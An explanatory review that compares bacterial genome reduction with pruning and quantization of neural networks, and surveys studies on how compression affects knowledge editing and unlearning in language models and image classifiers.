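To find out which genes a bacterium can do without, researchers often insert mobile pieces of DNA at random into a population, so that each cell has one interrupted gene, and see which cells survive. LeBlanc and Charles (2022), in *Bacterial genome reductions*, point out a weakness of this method. If a cell has two pathways for making the same essential substance, it can survive the loss of either, so the genes in both look dispensable even though removing both pathways would kill the cell. Pruning methods that score each weight of a network separately could have the same weakness.

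Testing whole reduced genomes avoids this problem. *Rewriting the blueprint of life by synthetic genomics and genome engineering* (Annaluru, Ramalingam and Chandrasegaran, 2015) reports that the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, did this with bacteria called mycoplasmas, building reduced genomes and transplanting them into living cells. One of the resulting strains, JCVI-syn3B, has 493 genes, compared with 901 in the strain it derives from. No organism that biologists can grow in pure culture has a smaller genome. The deleted genes include eight for repairing DNA. The strain isn't strictly minimal, because the researchers put back 19 genes to make it easier to work with.

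Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a minimal cell*, measured the fitness of this minimal cell and the uncut strain by growing each in competition with a labelled reference strain. The minimal cell's fitness was 53% lower. The team then grew four populations of each strain for 300 days, or about 2,000 generations, moving 1% of each culture to fresh medium every day. By the end, the minimal cell had regained almost all its lost fitness, averaging 0.998 on a scale where the original uncut strain scores 1. By this measure, it had adapted 39% faster than the uncut strain.

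The uncut strain was evolving too, so the minimal cell probably didn't catch up with it. The minimal cell rose from 0.47 to 0.998, a gain of about 0.53. If the uncut strain gained at a rate 1.39 times lower, it gained about 0.38 and reached 1.38. The minimal cell may also have adapted quickly because it had more damage to repair. When Moger-Reischer and colleagues measured maximum growth rate instead of success in competition, the two strains improved at similar rates. It is safer to conclude that removing the genes did not slow adaptation than that it sped it up.

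A large supply of mutations made adaptation easier. Both strains had mutation rates of about three per 100 million letters per generation, the highest recorded in any cellular organism. With more than 10 million cells in each population, Moger-Reischer and colleagues estimate that mutations hit every letter of the genome more than 250 times during the experiment. Selection also favoured an ability the uncut strain already had, which was growing well in the medium used throughout the experiment. The experiment is therefore closer to retraining a pruned network to restore its performance than to teaching it something new.

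Other bacteria have recovered from large deletions in a similar way. *Experimental evolution for the recovery of growth loss due to genome reduction* describes nine evolving populations of a bacterium with a reduced genome. A few mutations compensated for a large loss of DNA, and the nine populations had none of these mutations in common. Even a bacterium with a reduced genome seems able to improve its growth through many different mutations.

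### Removal and targeted edits

Overlap causes problems when a designer tries to make one particular change, whereas the minimal cell adapted through selection among millions of random changes. The cases therefore differ in both the kind of compactness and the kind of change. A fairer comparison would make the same targeted edit in a genome that has lost parts and in one that has not.

Moger-Reischer and colleagues made one such edit. During the experiment, populations of both strains had acquired mutations that cut short *ftsZ*, a gene involved in cell division. They used CRISPR to put one of these mutations into the original version of each strain. It raised fitness by 25% in the uncut strain and 14% in the minimal cell, but it made uncut cells 25% wider and minimal cells 19% narrower. Someone who had tested the edit only in the uncut strain would have predicted the wrong side effect in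 the minimal one. A developer who tests a correction on a full model and then applies it to a pruned copy takes a similar risk.

Removing DNA may even make a genome easier to edit. LeBlanc and Charles count ease of genetic manipulation among the biggest advantages of bacteria with reduced genomes, partly because these bacteria have simpler metabolisms and perform fewer functions. Removal also doesn't always reduce fitness. Deleting 6.9% of the genome of the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis*, including dormant viral DNA, shortened its generation time by 17%. This supports the rival argument that a system with fewer parts is easier to correct, at least when the missing parts did nothing useful.

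But a smaller genome probably tolerates fewer mistakes. Annaluru and colleagues describe a synthetic mycoplasma genome that stopped working when a single base pair was missing from an essential gene, while large insertions and deletions in non-essential regions had no visible effect. The minimal cell has few such regions because almost all of its genes matter for its fitness. Moger-Reischer and colleagues measured mutation rates only in surviving cells, so they could not tell whether fatal mutations had become more common. A population can survive fatal mutations in some cells because others live on, but a developer with a single network has only earlier copies to fall back on.

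The closest parallel to overlapping genes in a neural network is superposition, in which features share weights. Pruning is more like removing genes, provided the deleted weights were dispensable. But the training that often follows pruning could increase overlap, if the remaining weights take on the functions of the deleted ones while keeping their own. The network would then have less spare capacity for separating those functions. Separating functions took about 6% more DNA in the rewritten part of the virus T7 and 17% more in φX174, whose lengthened genome no longer fitted into its shell.

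## Editing and unlearning in a pruned or quantized language model

Researchers can make the same targeted correction in a full language model and in a compressed copy of it, a comparison that the genome experiments lacked. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. They combined compression, knowledge editing and unlearning in 417 ways, mostly on Llama-3 8B, and applied each pair in both orders.

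They conclude that compression hinders editing and unlearning, but for editing this combines two different findings. Compressing an edited model often destroyed the edit. Editing an already pruned model usually worked much better, and sometimes almost as well as editing the full model.

### The set-up and the two measures

Two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, set 25 to 75% of the weights to zero. Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged, while SparseGPT adjusts them to compensate for the removed ones. Two quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ, stored the weights in 2 to 8 bits instead of 16. AWQ protects the small share of weights that matter most to the output, and GPTQ quantizes each weight matrix column by column.

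Kolbeinsson and colleagues used three editing methods, which were ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, and MEMIT, which calculates a change to the weights of five layers. With each method, they made 50 edits at once and averaged the results over ten such batches. The edit success score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the intended one. The generalization score measures the same overlap for ten rephrasings of the question. To track general damage, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, where guessing earns 0.25. Llama-3 8B scored 0.62 before any changes.

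They also defined two measures of how badly a pair of changes conflict. Order-free error is how far the better of the two orders falls short of a perfect score. Order sensitivity is the difference between the two orders. For example, MEMIT followed by 25% pruning with Wanda gave an edit success of 0.70, and the reverse order gave 0.95. The order-free error is 1 − 0.95, or 0.05, and the order sensitivity is about 0.25. (The printed formula for order-free error takes the lower score, but the published values match the higher one, as the description in words requires.)

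### Pruning an edited model, and editing a pruned one

Edit success in models pruned with SparseGPT depended heavily on which step came first:

| Sparsity | MMLU, pruned only | Fine-tuning: edit first | Fine-tuning: prune first | LoRA: edit first | LoRA: prune first | MEMIT: edit first | MEMIT: prune first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
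| 35% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 45% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 55% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 65% | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without pruning, the three editors scored 0.99, 1.00 and 0.89 respectively.

At 55% sparsity, a model scored 0.33 on facts taught by fine-tuning if it was pruned after the fine-tuning, and 0.95 if it was pruned before. Both models scored 0.44 on MMLU, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have seen no difference between them.

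Pruning a network after fine-tuning it on 50 new facts can remove those facts, probably because methods such as Wanda decide which weights to keep partly by running a small sample of text through the network. A weight that matters only for the new facts will appear unimportant in that sample. Fine-tuning after pruning instead puts the new facts into weights that the method has already kept.

Most compressed models have to be decompressed before anyone can edit them, so for the "prune first" results, Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed the models again after the edit. The edits therefore had to survive a second round of pruning. Fine-tuning made very small changes, so the second round probably removed much the same weights as the first. LoRA used a learning rate 500 times as high, and its larger changes may have altered which weights the second round removed. If so, LoRA's falling scores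 partly reflect the repeated pruning, and the pruned network may be easier to edit than they suggest.

The effect of the order of editing and pruning varies between models. With MEMIT and Wanda, the gap between the two orders was about 0.25 in Llama-3 8B, but 0.00 in Mistral 7B and 0.01 in Yi 1.5 9B, which are similar in size. Even in Llama-3 8B, the two orders scored 0.85 and 0.86 at 35% sparsity. The evidence is firmer for fine-tuning and LoRA, because their gaps widen steadily from 35 to 55% sparsity with both pruning methods. All these results date from 2024 and come from models with 1 to 9 billion weights.

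### Two quantizers with the same exam score

Quantization to 8 bits did no visible harm to edits in either order, and quantization to 2 bits ruined the whole model. At 4 bits, the result depended on the quantizer:

| Order | Edit success with AWQ | Edit success with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then quantization | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Quantization, then fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| LoRA, then quantization | 0.91 | 0.58 |
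| Quantization, then LoRA | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| MEMIT, then quantization | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Quantization, then MEMIT | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Neither MMLU scores nor perplexity on Wikipedia text reliably indicated how well a model's edits worked. All twelve models scored between 0.57 and 0.59 on MMLU. The model quantized with GPTQ before fine-tuning had a lower perplexity (6.4) than the model fine-tuned first (12.9), but its edits were far worse.

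The two quantizers differ slightly on harder tests. Von Rad and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept 87% of its multi-step reasoning score with AWQ and 81% with GPTQ, although the two MMLU scores were almost identical. That six-point difference can hardly explain why LoRA scored 1.00 with one quantizer and 0.21 with the other.

Rounding may partly explain why GPTQ gave worse results when it was applied before editing. In a model already quantized to 4 bits, every weight sits on one of 16 levels. If an edit moves a weight by less than half the distance to the next level, quantizing again moves it back. In a full-precision model, some weights lie so close to the boundary between two levels that even a tiny change can make them round to a different one. Rounding doesn't explain why AWQ, which should face the same problem, had no trouble with edits in either order.

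Editing worked well even after AWQ had quantized the model to 3 bits. Fine-tuning and LoRA both scored 1.00 for edit success, although the model's MMLU score had dropped to 0.51. When editing came before quantization, they scored 0.70 and 0.46, respectively. A network can evidently lose some general knowledge to compression and still learn every new fact.

### General damage or resistance to correction?

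Heavy compression generally degrades a model's performance, so a low edit score may not mean that correction in particular has become harder. Comparing the edits with knowledge the model had before the edits can help check this. At 55% sparsity, SparseGPT preserved about half of the MMLU score above guessing. Edits made by fine-tuning before pruning kept a third of their score, and those made by LoRA kept a sixth. At 45% sparsity, MMLU kept 78% of its score above guessing, fine-tuning edits kept 65% of theirs, and LoRA edits kept 36%.

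Edits therefore faded faster than older knowledge. The comparison is rough, because choosing from four answers is easier than producing one. The edits themselves seem fragile, since Cheng and colleagues found that later fine-tuning also erases them.

Fine-tuning scored high on models pruned before the edit, which shows that a generally damaged network can still learn a new answer, but not that the edited model is useful. At 75% sparsity, fine-tuning still achieved an edit success of 0.58, even though the model did no better than guessing on MMLU and its perplexity was 98, compared with 5.5 for the original.

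Rephrased questions are a stricter test of an edit than the exact question. In the full model, fine-tuning scored 0.99 on the exact question and 0.82 on rephrasings, a ratio of 83%. When the model was pruned before the edit, this ratio fell to 78% at 25% sparsity, 69% at 55% and 43% at 75%. When the model was edited first, the ratio stayed close to 79% up to 55% sparsity, although the general damage to the model was similar.

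A heavily pruned network thus seems to learn a new fact more as a fixed string of words. Alternatively, the edits that survive later pruning may be the strongest ones, which would make them generalize better. Even so, this result is the study's clearest sign that pruned networks are harder to edit well. The much smaller Llama-3.2 1B showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning after pruning with Wanda scored 1.00 on exact questions but 0.65 on rephrasings, while fine-tuning before pruning scored 0.90 and 0.75.

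The study provides little evidence about side effects, which the main hypothesis predicts. Its locality score counts correct answers to unrelated questions, and the unedited model scored only 0.04, so editing could barely lower the score.

Perplexity is a better measure of side effects. Editing with LoRA raised it from 5.5 to 19 in the full model, from 5.9 to 30 in the 4-bit AWQ model and from 7.5 to 55 in the 3-bit one. All three learned the new answers perfectly, but editing did more damage to the compressed models, as the hypothesis predicts. However, perplexity after LoRA editing fluctuated even at high precision (17 at 6 bits and 22 at 8). Fine-tuning raised perplexity by less than 2% in the same three models, so whether compression increases side effects may depend on how much the editing method disturbs the model.

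### Unlearning after pruning

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested unlearning with 3,260 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity from WMDP, a test used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. A lower score means better unlearning, down to about 0.25, the score expected from guessing.

The most reliable of their three methods, RMU, trains the network so that hazardous text produces disturbed internal activity. It lowered the full model's score from 0.58 to 0.29. In combination with Wanda, the scores were:

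| Sparsity | Pruned only | RMU, then pruning | Pruning, then RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 35% | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 55% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

RMU removed 88% of the full model's score above guessing. It removed 77% in a model pruned by 25%, 44% in one pruned by 45%, and nothing in one pruned by 55%.

The hazardous knowledge that remained after pruning also remained after unlearning. General damage cannot explain this failure, because damage lowers WMDP scores and so makes unlearning look more effective than it is. This result is stronger evidence of resistance to correction than any of the editing results.

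The pruned networks may have needed different RMU settings, however. Kolbeinsson and colleagues chose the settings by searching on the full model, and they report that most settings either changed nothing or did serious harm. In the model pruned by 45%, RMU left the MMLU score unchanged at 0.52, whereas it had lowered the full model's score by five points. The correction seems to have been too weak for this network rather than too destructive. A stronger one might have worked, but how much it would have harmed other abilities is unknown.

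The pruning method also mattered. RMU lowered the score to 0.31 after SparseGPT had removed 45% of the weights, but only to 0.39 after Wanda. The two quantizers again differed, with RMU lowering the score to 0.27 in a model already quantized to 4 bits with AWQ but only to 0.45 in one quantized with GPTQ. When RMU was applied before GPTQ, the score was 0.27.

There was one clear exception to the finding that unlearning works better before pruning. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the correct next word less likely, and it lowered WMDP scores further in models that were already pruned. After 45% pruning with SparseGPT it reached 0.31, compared with 0.42 in the other order. But MMLU fell from 0.45 to 0.33 at the same time, and the method made perplexity infinite in both orders, so the model had lost much more than its hazardous knowledge. (Experiments with other methods have found that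 pruning can help unlearning.)

Gradient difference, a variant that also trains the model to keep predicting ordinary text, sometimes worked better when applied after quantization. With 4-bit GPTQ, the WMDP score was about the same in either order (0.27 and 0.24), but the MMLU score was 0.56 when quantization came first and 0.32 when it came last.

The order that works best for editing can be the worst for unlearning. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also applied pruning (Wanda), editing (MEMIT) and unlearning (RMU) to the same model, a version of Llama-3 8B trained to follow instructions, in all six possible orders. Pruning, then editing, then unlearning gave the highest edit success (99%) but the worst unlearning, with the model still answering 35% of WMDP questions correctly. Unlearning, then editing, then pruning gave the best unlearning, with 26% answered correctly, but the lowest edit success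 (75%). A developer who has to do all three must decide whether editing or unlearning matters more. None of these experiments tried to change a model's values.

### Correcting the full copy and compressing it again

A developer who has kept the original network can correct it and compress it again. It then hardly matters whether the old compressed copy resists correction, as long as the correction survives compression.

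Editing a model before compressing it mostly works for facts when the compression is mild. Edits by each of the three editing methods tested scored at least as well after 8-bit quantization as before it, and between 0.91 and 0.95 after 4-bit quantization with AWQ. Heavy pruning destroys existing edits, so a developer would do better to edit after pruning, at least with fine-tuning.

Quantizing a model after unlearning can restore much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, made models unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter novels, then quantized them. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

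Before unlearning, one of these models scored 99.8 out of 100 on reproducing passages from the novels. Unlearning reduced this to 13.0, but 4-bit quantization raised it again to 75.6. A 4-bit copy that had never gone through unlearning scored 85.3. Quantizing to 4 bits also reversed a side effect of unlearning, the loss of related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. The score for that knowledge rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the other copy's 50.5. Quantizing to 8 bits instead left the score on the passages low, at 12.4.

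Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to rounding. In their example, the largest weight is 200. At 4 bits, the levels are 25 apart, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to zero. At 8 bits, the levels are about 1.6 apart. Unlearning methods that protect the model's other abilities use a low learning rate and change each weight very little, so most weights round to the same levels as before unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) likewise argues that when a weight changes by less than half the distance between levels, its old and new values have a significant chance of rounding to the same number.

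Some small weight changes survive rounding, though. If weights are spread evenly across their rounding intervals, shifting each by one hundredth of an interval pushes about one in a hundred into the next interval, which changes its rounded value by a full level. On average, the change is preserved but is coarser and noisier, so rounding may be only part of the explanation.

A later test found much smaller reversals. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied six existing unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B and tested them on three kinds of hazardous knowledge and on memorized Harry Potter text. The average change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest 4-bit interval. Yet in 44 of the 48 combinations of method, model and content, quantization reversed the unlearning by less than four percentage points or not at all. The largest reversal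 was 13 points. On the Harry Potter text, the largest reversal for Llama was about one point.

Some of those models had too little general ability left to recover much. Gradient ascent, for example, cut Llama's score on hazardous biology from 76 to 26%, and quantization raised it to 31%. But its MMLU score had already dropped from 60 to 24%, about the level of guessing. Other methods survived quantization without such damage. *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose effects lasted at both 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. In the experiments by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, the score after RMU stayed the same or fell with 4-bit quantization. Storing weights in 4 bits can therefore reverse unlearning with some methods, but it doesn't do so in general.

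Pruning can reverse unlearning too. After unlearning with gradient difference, Llama-3 8B scored 0.26 on WMDP. Pruning 45% of its weights with Wanda raised the score to 0.46, close to the 0.50 of the pruned model without unlearning. SparseGPT at the same sparsity raised it only to 0.28. Because the effect can vary this much between pruning methods, developers have to test the compressed copy they intend to release.

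Developers can also design a correction to persist after quantization. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and restricted the changes to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In one version, the score on the Harry Potter passages stayed at about 16 after quantization. In another, a truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Larger weight changes are more likely to persist after rounding, but they are also more likely to affect the model's other behavior.

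Sadhu and colleagues confine the unlearning changes to about 3% of the weights, chosen because they seem to produce the unwanted answers, and then enlarge each change until it is at least as wide as the narrowest quantization interval. This lowered Llama's score on hazardous biology from 76% to 43%, and quantization lowered it further, to 39%, instead of reversing the correction. The MMLU score fell by three points. Much of the hazardous knowledge remained, since 39% is still above the 25% expected from guessing.

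### When only the compressed copy is at hand

Sometimes the people who need a correction can't use the uncompressed model. For example, a phone's owner may want to add their address to the model on the phone without sending it to a server, to keep it private. In *MobiEdit*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the full-precision weights of Qwen2.5-3B take up 12 gigabytes, which often exhausts the memory of a 16-gigabyte phone. Standard editing methods needed over 46 gigabytes in their tests.

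One editing method quantizes almost the whole model to 8- or 16-bit integers and keeps full precision only where the edit happens. To avoid storing the intermediate values that ordinary training needs, it shifts an internal vector slightly in one direction and then the opposite one, compares the two losses, and moves the vector towards the lower one. It uses the result to calculate a change to the weights of a single layer.

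Edit success was 80.1 out of 100, 13.9 points below MEMIT and another multi-layer editor. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to changing only one layer, so it isn't clear that quantization lowered the score. The experiment shows that an almost fully quantized network can be edited to store new facts if the few weights that have to change keep their precision.

Anyone who downloads a model published only in low precision has a similar problem, since the original weights stay with the developer. They can convert the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers and edit those, but this doesn't restore the detail that rounding removed. If they quantize the result again, they may lose the edit, as happened with GPTQ. Or they can leave the 4-bit weights unchanged and put the correction into added LoRA weights.

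Lakra and Feng (2026), in *CACHE-UK*, took this second approach with OpenLLaMA-3B, a 4-bit model with about 3 billion weights. They wanted to keep a financial assistant up to date with facts such as Murray Auchincloss replacing Bernard Looney as head of BP in 2023. Their new editor changes only the LoRA weights and weakens later edits whenever it detects too much damage to other facts. They compared it with four existing editors, which they reimplemented to run on the quantized model.

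All five editors succeeded almost every time on the exact prompt. On paraphrases, the new editor succeeded 28% of the time and the other four 12 to 22%. The new editor ended at about 55% on a score for damage to facts that should not have changed (lower is better), and the others ended at 61 to 66%.

Lakra and Feng attribute these failures to 4-bit storage, but they did not run the same edits on a full-precision copy, and their figures come from a single run. Results from Llama-3 8B make their explanation doubtful. After 4-bit quantization with AWQ, fine-tuning scored 0.84 on rephrased questions, compared with 0.82 in the full model, and the other two editors also did slightly better than in the full model. The poor results in OpenLLaMA-3B may be due more to the model, the adapted editors or the long sequence of edits than to its 4-bit weights.

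## Pruning or distillation as an aid to unlearning

Unlearning worked less well on pruned copies of Llama-3 8B, at least with the most reliable method, but pruning has helped with unlearning in image classifiers. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed 95% of a classifier's weights and found that fast unlearning methods then worked better than on the full network. Their advice is to "prune first, then unlearn".

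### Removing a class of images

The standard for successful unlearning comes from privacy law. When people withdraw their data, the developer should ideally end up with the network that training without those data would have produced. Jia and colleagues treat retraining from scratch on the remaining data as the gold standard because it produces exactly that network. Retraining is slow, and the methods they tested are faster approximations of it. A good approximation scores about the same as the retrained network on every measure, so a higher score isn't always better.

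Suppose a developer removes a random tenth of a network's training photographs and retrains it on the rest. The retrained network still labels about 95% of the removed photographs correctly, because it was trained on many similar ones. An unlearning method that makes the network fail on half of them has therefore damaged it. But if the developer removes every photograph of a frog, the retrained network never learns the label "frog", so it should fail on all of them.

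In their main test, Jia and colleagues made ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, unlearn a whole class of images. The network had been trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training photographs, which are divided into ten classes. They measured how many of the removed images the network then misclassified, how many of the remaining training images and of new images it classified correctly, and how long the unlearning took. They also ran a membership inference attack, which uses a network's confidence to guess whether it was trained on a given image.

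They compared four quick methods:

- Fine-tuning trains the network for ten more passes through the remaining images and relies on forgetting to erase the rest.
- Gradient ascent moves the weights so as to increase the loss on the removed images.
- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, scaled by an estimate of how much each one matters for the remaining images.
- Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the removed images, and shifts them by that amount.

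To prune the network, they deleted the smallest weights all at once. Their settings indicate that they then trained the surviving weights again, for 182 passes through the data. These are the results in percent, for the full network and for one pruned by 95%:

| Method | Removed images wrong: full | Pruned | Remaining images right: full | Pruned | New images right: full | Pruned | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
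| Retraining | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 43 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.5 | 73.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 2.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.7 | 86.6 | 82.6 | 0.3 |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 39 |
| Influence unlearning | 87.8 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 3.3 |

Pruning improved fine-tuning by 51 points with no visible side effects. It improved gradient ascent by five points, but the pruned network then did five points worse on the remaining images and four points worse on new ones, which is the kind of side effect the main hypothesis predicts. Gradient ascent trains only on the removed images, so it does nothing to preserve performance on the others. Fine-tuning repeatedly trains on the remaining images.

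Pruning helped unlearning more as sparsity increased, with a marked benefit for fine-tuning above 90% sparsity. At 99%, unlearning was better, but accuracy fell somewhat on both the remaining and the new images. This fits the idea that the first 95% of weights removed were mostly unnecessary and that further pruning removed weights the network needed.

ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was also a favourable case. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, pruning raised fine-tuning's score on removed images from 15% to 46%. On the much larger ImageNet, where Jia and colleagues pruned only 83% of the weights to preserve accuracy, the score rose from 64% to 75%. The gain was only seven or eight points in two other classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and VGG-16's scores varied by about that much between runs.

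When the task was to unlearn a random tenth of the images instead of a whole class, pruning brought all four methods closer to retraining on average, but the gaps were already small. After influence unlearning, the full network misclassified 2.0% of the removed images, compared with 5.4% after retraining. For the pruned network, the figures were 6.5% and 6.8%. However, pruning also lowered accuracy on the remaining images after influence unlearning, from 98% to 95%.

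### The 77% gain, and the cost of pruning

The most striking result in the study, a 77-percentage-point gain in unlearning, came from an unpruned network. Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned the full network with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights (an ℓ1 penalty). This pushes weights towards zero, but they did not delete any. The share of removed images the network got wrong rose from 22.5 to 100%, and it still labelled 93.4% of new images correctly.

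The penalty may work for a reason other than sparsity. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, and training on the remaining images restores only the weights those images need. A weight that served only the removed class would shrink toward zero, so the penalty would be a good way to erase information even if the network did not end up sparse.

The pruning method also affects unlearning. In iterative pruning, a developer removes some weights, retrains the network and repeats both steps until the network reaches the desired sparsity. This method gave the best accuracy on new images, but unlearning got worse as sparsity increased. Jia and colleagues suggest that repeated training on the full dataset makes the sparse network depend more on the data it should later forget.

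The times in the table apparently leave out the time needed to make the sparse network. Ten passes of fine-tuning took 2.5 minutes, so 182 passes would take about 45 minutes, roughly as long as retraining. Pruning first therefore saves time only for a developer who wants a pruned network anyway.

In an experiment closer to a safety correction, Jia and colleagues trained a network with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it give a chosen wrong answer whenever a small patch appears in the picture. Pruning alone left the backdoor working every time. Fine-tuning on clean images weakened it with little loss of ordinary accuracy. As before, the correction worked better on a network pruned to 90% sparsity than on the full one.

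### The error bound, term by term

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which concerns the use of gradient ascent to remove a single training example. Training moves the weights in many small steps, each following the gradient of the loss on some of the data. Gradient ascent tries to undo the example's contribution by adding its gradient back. Some error remains, because the example also shifted the weights from which every later step started. The distance between the resulting weights and those of a retrained network is at most about

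(η²/2) · (t − 1) · ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ · σ(m).

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. It appears squared because the example first moves the weights by an amount proportional to η, and later steps multiply the resulting change in the gradient by η again. Halving the learning rate cuts the bound to a quarter.

The number of training steps is t. More steps give the example's early effect more chances to alter what follows.

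The next term is the distance the active weights moved during training. The mask, m, has a 1 for each weight that pruning keeps and a 0 for each it deletes. Multiplying θₜ − θ₀, the difference between the final and initial weights, by m removes the deleted weights.

The last term, σ(m), is the largest curvature of the loss among the active weights. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If the curvature were zero, the later training steps would have been the same without the example, so adding its gradient back would undo its effect exactly.

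Pruning can shrink the last two terms, which are the distance the weights move during training and the largest curvature. Suppose 100 weights each move by 0.1. The distance is √(100 × 0.01), or 1. If only five of those weights are active, it is √(5 × 0.01), or about 0.22. The largest curvature cannot rise if pruning removes some of the curvature values and leaves the rest unchanged.

In a real pruned network, other factors also change. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, which have probably moved further than average. Five weights that each moved by 0.4 would give a distance of 0.89. The pruned network's weights also differ from the original's, and the loss may curve more sharply around them.

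The experiments are better evidence than the theory. Even where the bound shrinks, the actual error may not. A network with every weight deleted has a bound of zero, since it has no active weight that could differ from a retrained one, but it is useless. The bound also measures distance between weights rather than differences in behaviour, and it does not measure side effects. The derivation ignores terms with higher powers of the learning rate and assumes that the mask is fixed in advance. In the experiments, when a whole class had to be forgotten, gradient ascent, the method the bound describes, gained least from pruning, while fine-tuning, which the bound does not cover, gained most.

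### Traces of deleted data in the pruning mask

When a developer prunes a trained network, the choice of which weights to remove (the mask) depends on all the training data, including data that people later withdraw. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, argue that the mask can therefore carry traces of the deleted data. They trained ResNet-18 and pruned it to 60% sparsity, once with all the data and once with 5% of the data left out. Only about 58% of the pruned weights were the same in both networks. Ordinary unlearning leaves the pruned weights at zero, so it cannot change the mask.

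The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. If two networks each lose 60% of their weights at random, a weight missing from one has a 60% chance of being missing from the other. An overlap of 58% may therefore be no more than chance would produce, depending on how Xiao and colleagues counted it. They don't report how much the masks differ between two networks trained on the same data in different random orders, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the deleted data.

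Their remedy, un-pruning, gives the deleted weights new values, runs an existing unlearning method on the whole network and restores the deleted weights that end up largest. After several rounds, it prunes the network back to its original sparsity. Images reconstructed from the network then resembled the training images somewhat less, with a similarity score of 0.38 instead of 0.44. But at 40% sparsity, four of the six unlearning methods made almost no difference to the distance between the network's weights and those of a network retrained and pruned without the data. The distance was 19.06 before un-pruning and at least 19.03 after it with those four methods. The best method reduced it to 16.5.

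Xiao and colleagues also cast doubt on membership inference as a test of unlearning. They could get almost any score between 0 and 1 by slightly changing the mix of training and test images used to build the attack. This weakens one of the measures in the earlier study, but not the counts of misclassified images.

Traces in the pruning mask matter for privacy even if they have no visible effect, but for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability, they matter only if they help that ability come back.

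### Why pruning helped ResNet-18 and hindered Llama-3

Pruning probably removed very different amounts of spare capacity from the two networks. ResNet-18 has far more weights than it needs to tell ten kinds of small pictures apart, and about half a million of them performed as well as all 11 million. Llama-3 8B probably had less to spare because it was trained for much longer, and its exam score fell when Kolbeinsson and colleagues removed only 45% of its weights. They also didn't retrain it afterwards. By the wide definition of compression, a classifier pruned by 95% may be less compressed than a language model pruned by 45%.

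Jia and colleagues also had every image of the unwanted class, and they could fine-tune on the whole of the remaining training set ten times. Hazardous knowledge in a language model, by contrast, comes from an unknown number of documents and overlaps with ordinary biology and computing. Going over the rest of the training data ten times would take far more compute than the original training, so the method that gained most from pruning in the classifier is impractical for a large language model.

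The studies also defined success differently. Jia and colleagues measured how close each network came to a retrained one, so removing too much could count as an error. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had no version of Llama-3 trained without the hazardous text, and measured how close the model came to guessing. Jia and colleagues compared pruning before unlearning only with not pruning at all, so their results don't show whether a developer who needs a small network should prune or unlearn first.

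Both studies used gradient ascent, and their results for it are more alike. In ResNet-18, gradient ascent removed more from the pruned network but also did more damage. In Llama-3, it removed more hazardous knowledge after SparseGPT pruning, but the model's exam score dropped sharply.

A difference in the strength of the correction could explain part of the disagreement. In their main experiments, both studies used the same settings across sparsity levels, but the same learning rate may be a strong correction for one network and a weak one for another. Gradient ascent seems to have had a stronger effect on the pruned classifier, while RMU seems to have been too weak on the pruned language model. A fairer test would adjust the settings for each network until all of them had lost the same amount of unwanted knowledge, and then compare the side effects.

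The Llama-3 results are more relevant to deployed language models. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their approach on language tasks. Their experiments do show that removing weights need not make a network harder to correct, provided it keeps its accuracy and the correction uses plenty of the data the network should retain.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

A network that fails on every frog picture may still retain most of what it learned about frogs, in which case a little further training can restore its ability to recognize them. Neither study checked for this. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make removal withstand further training.

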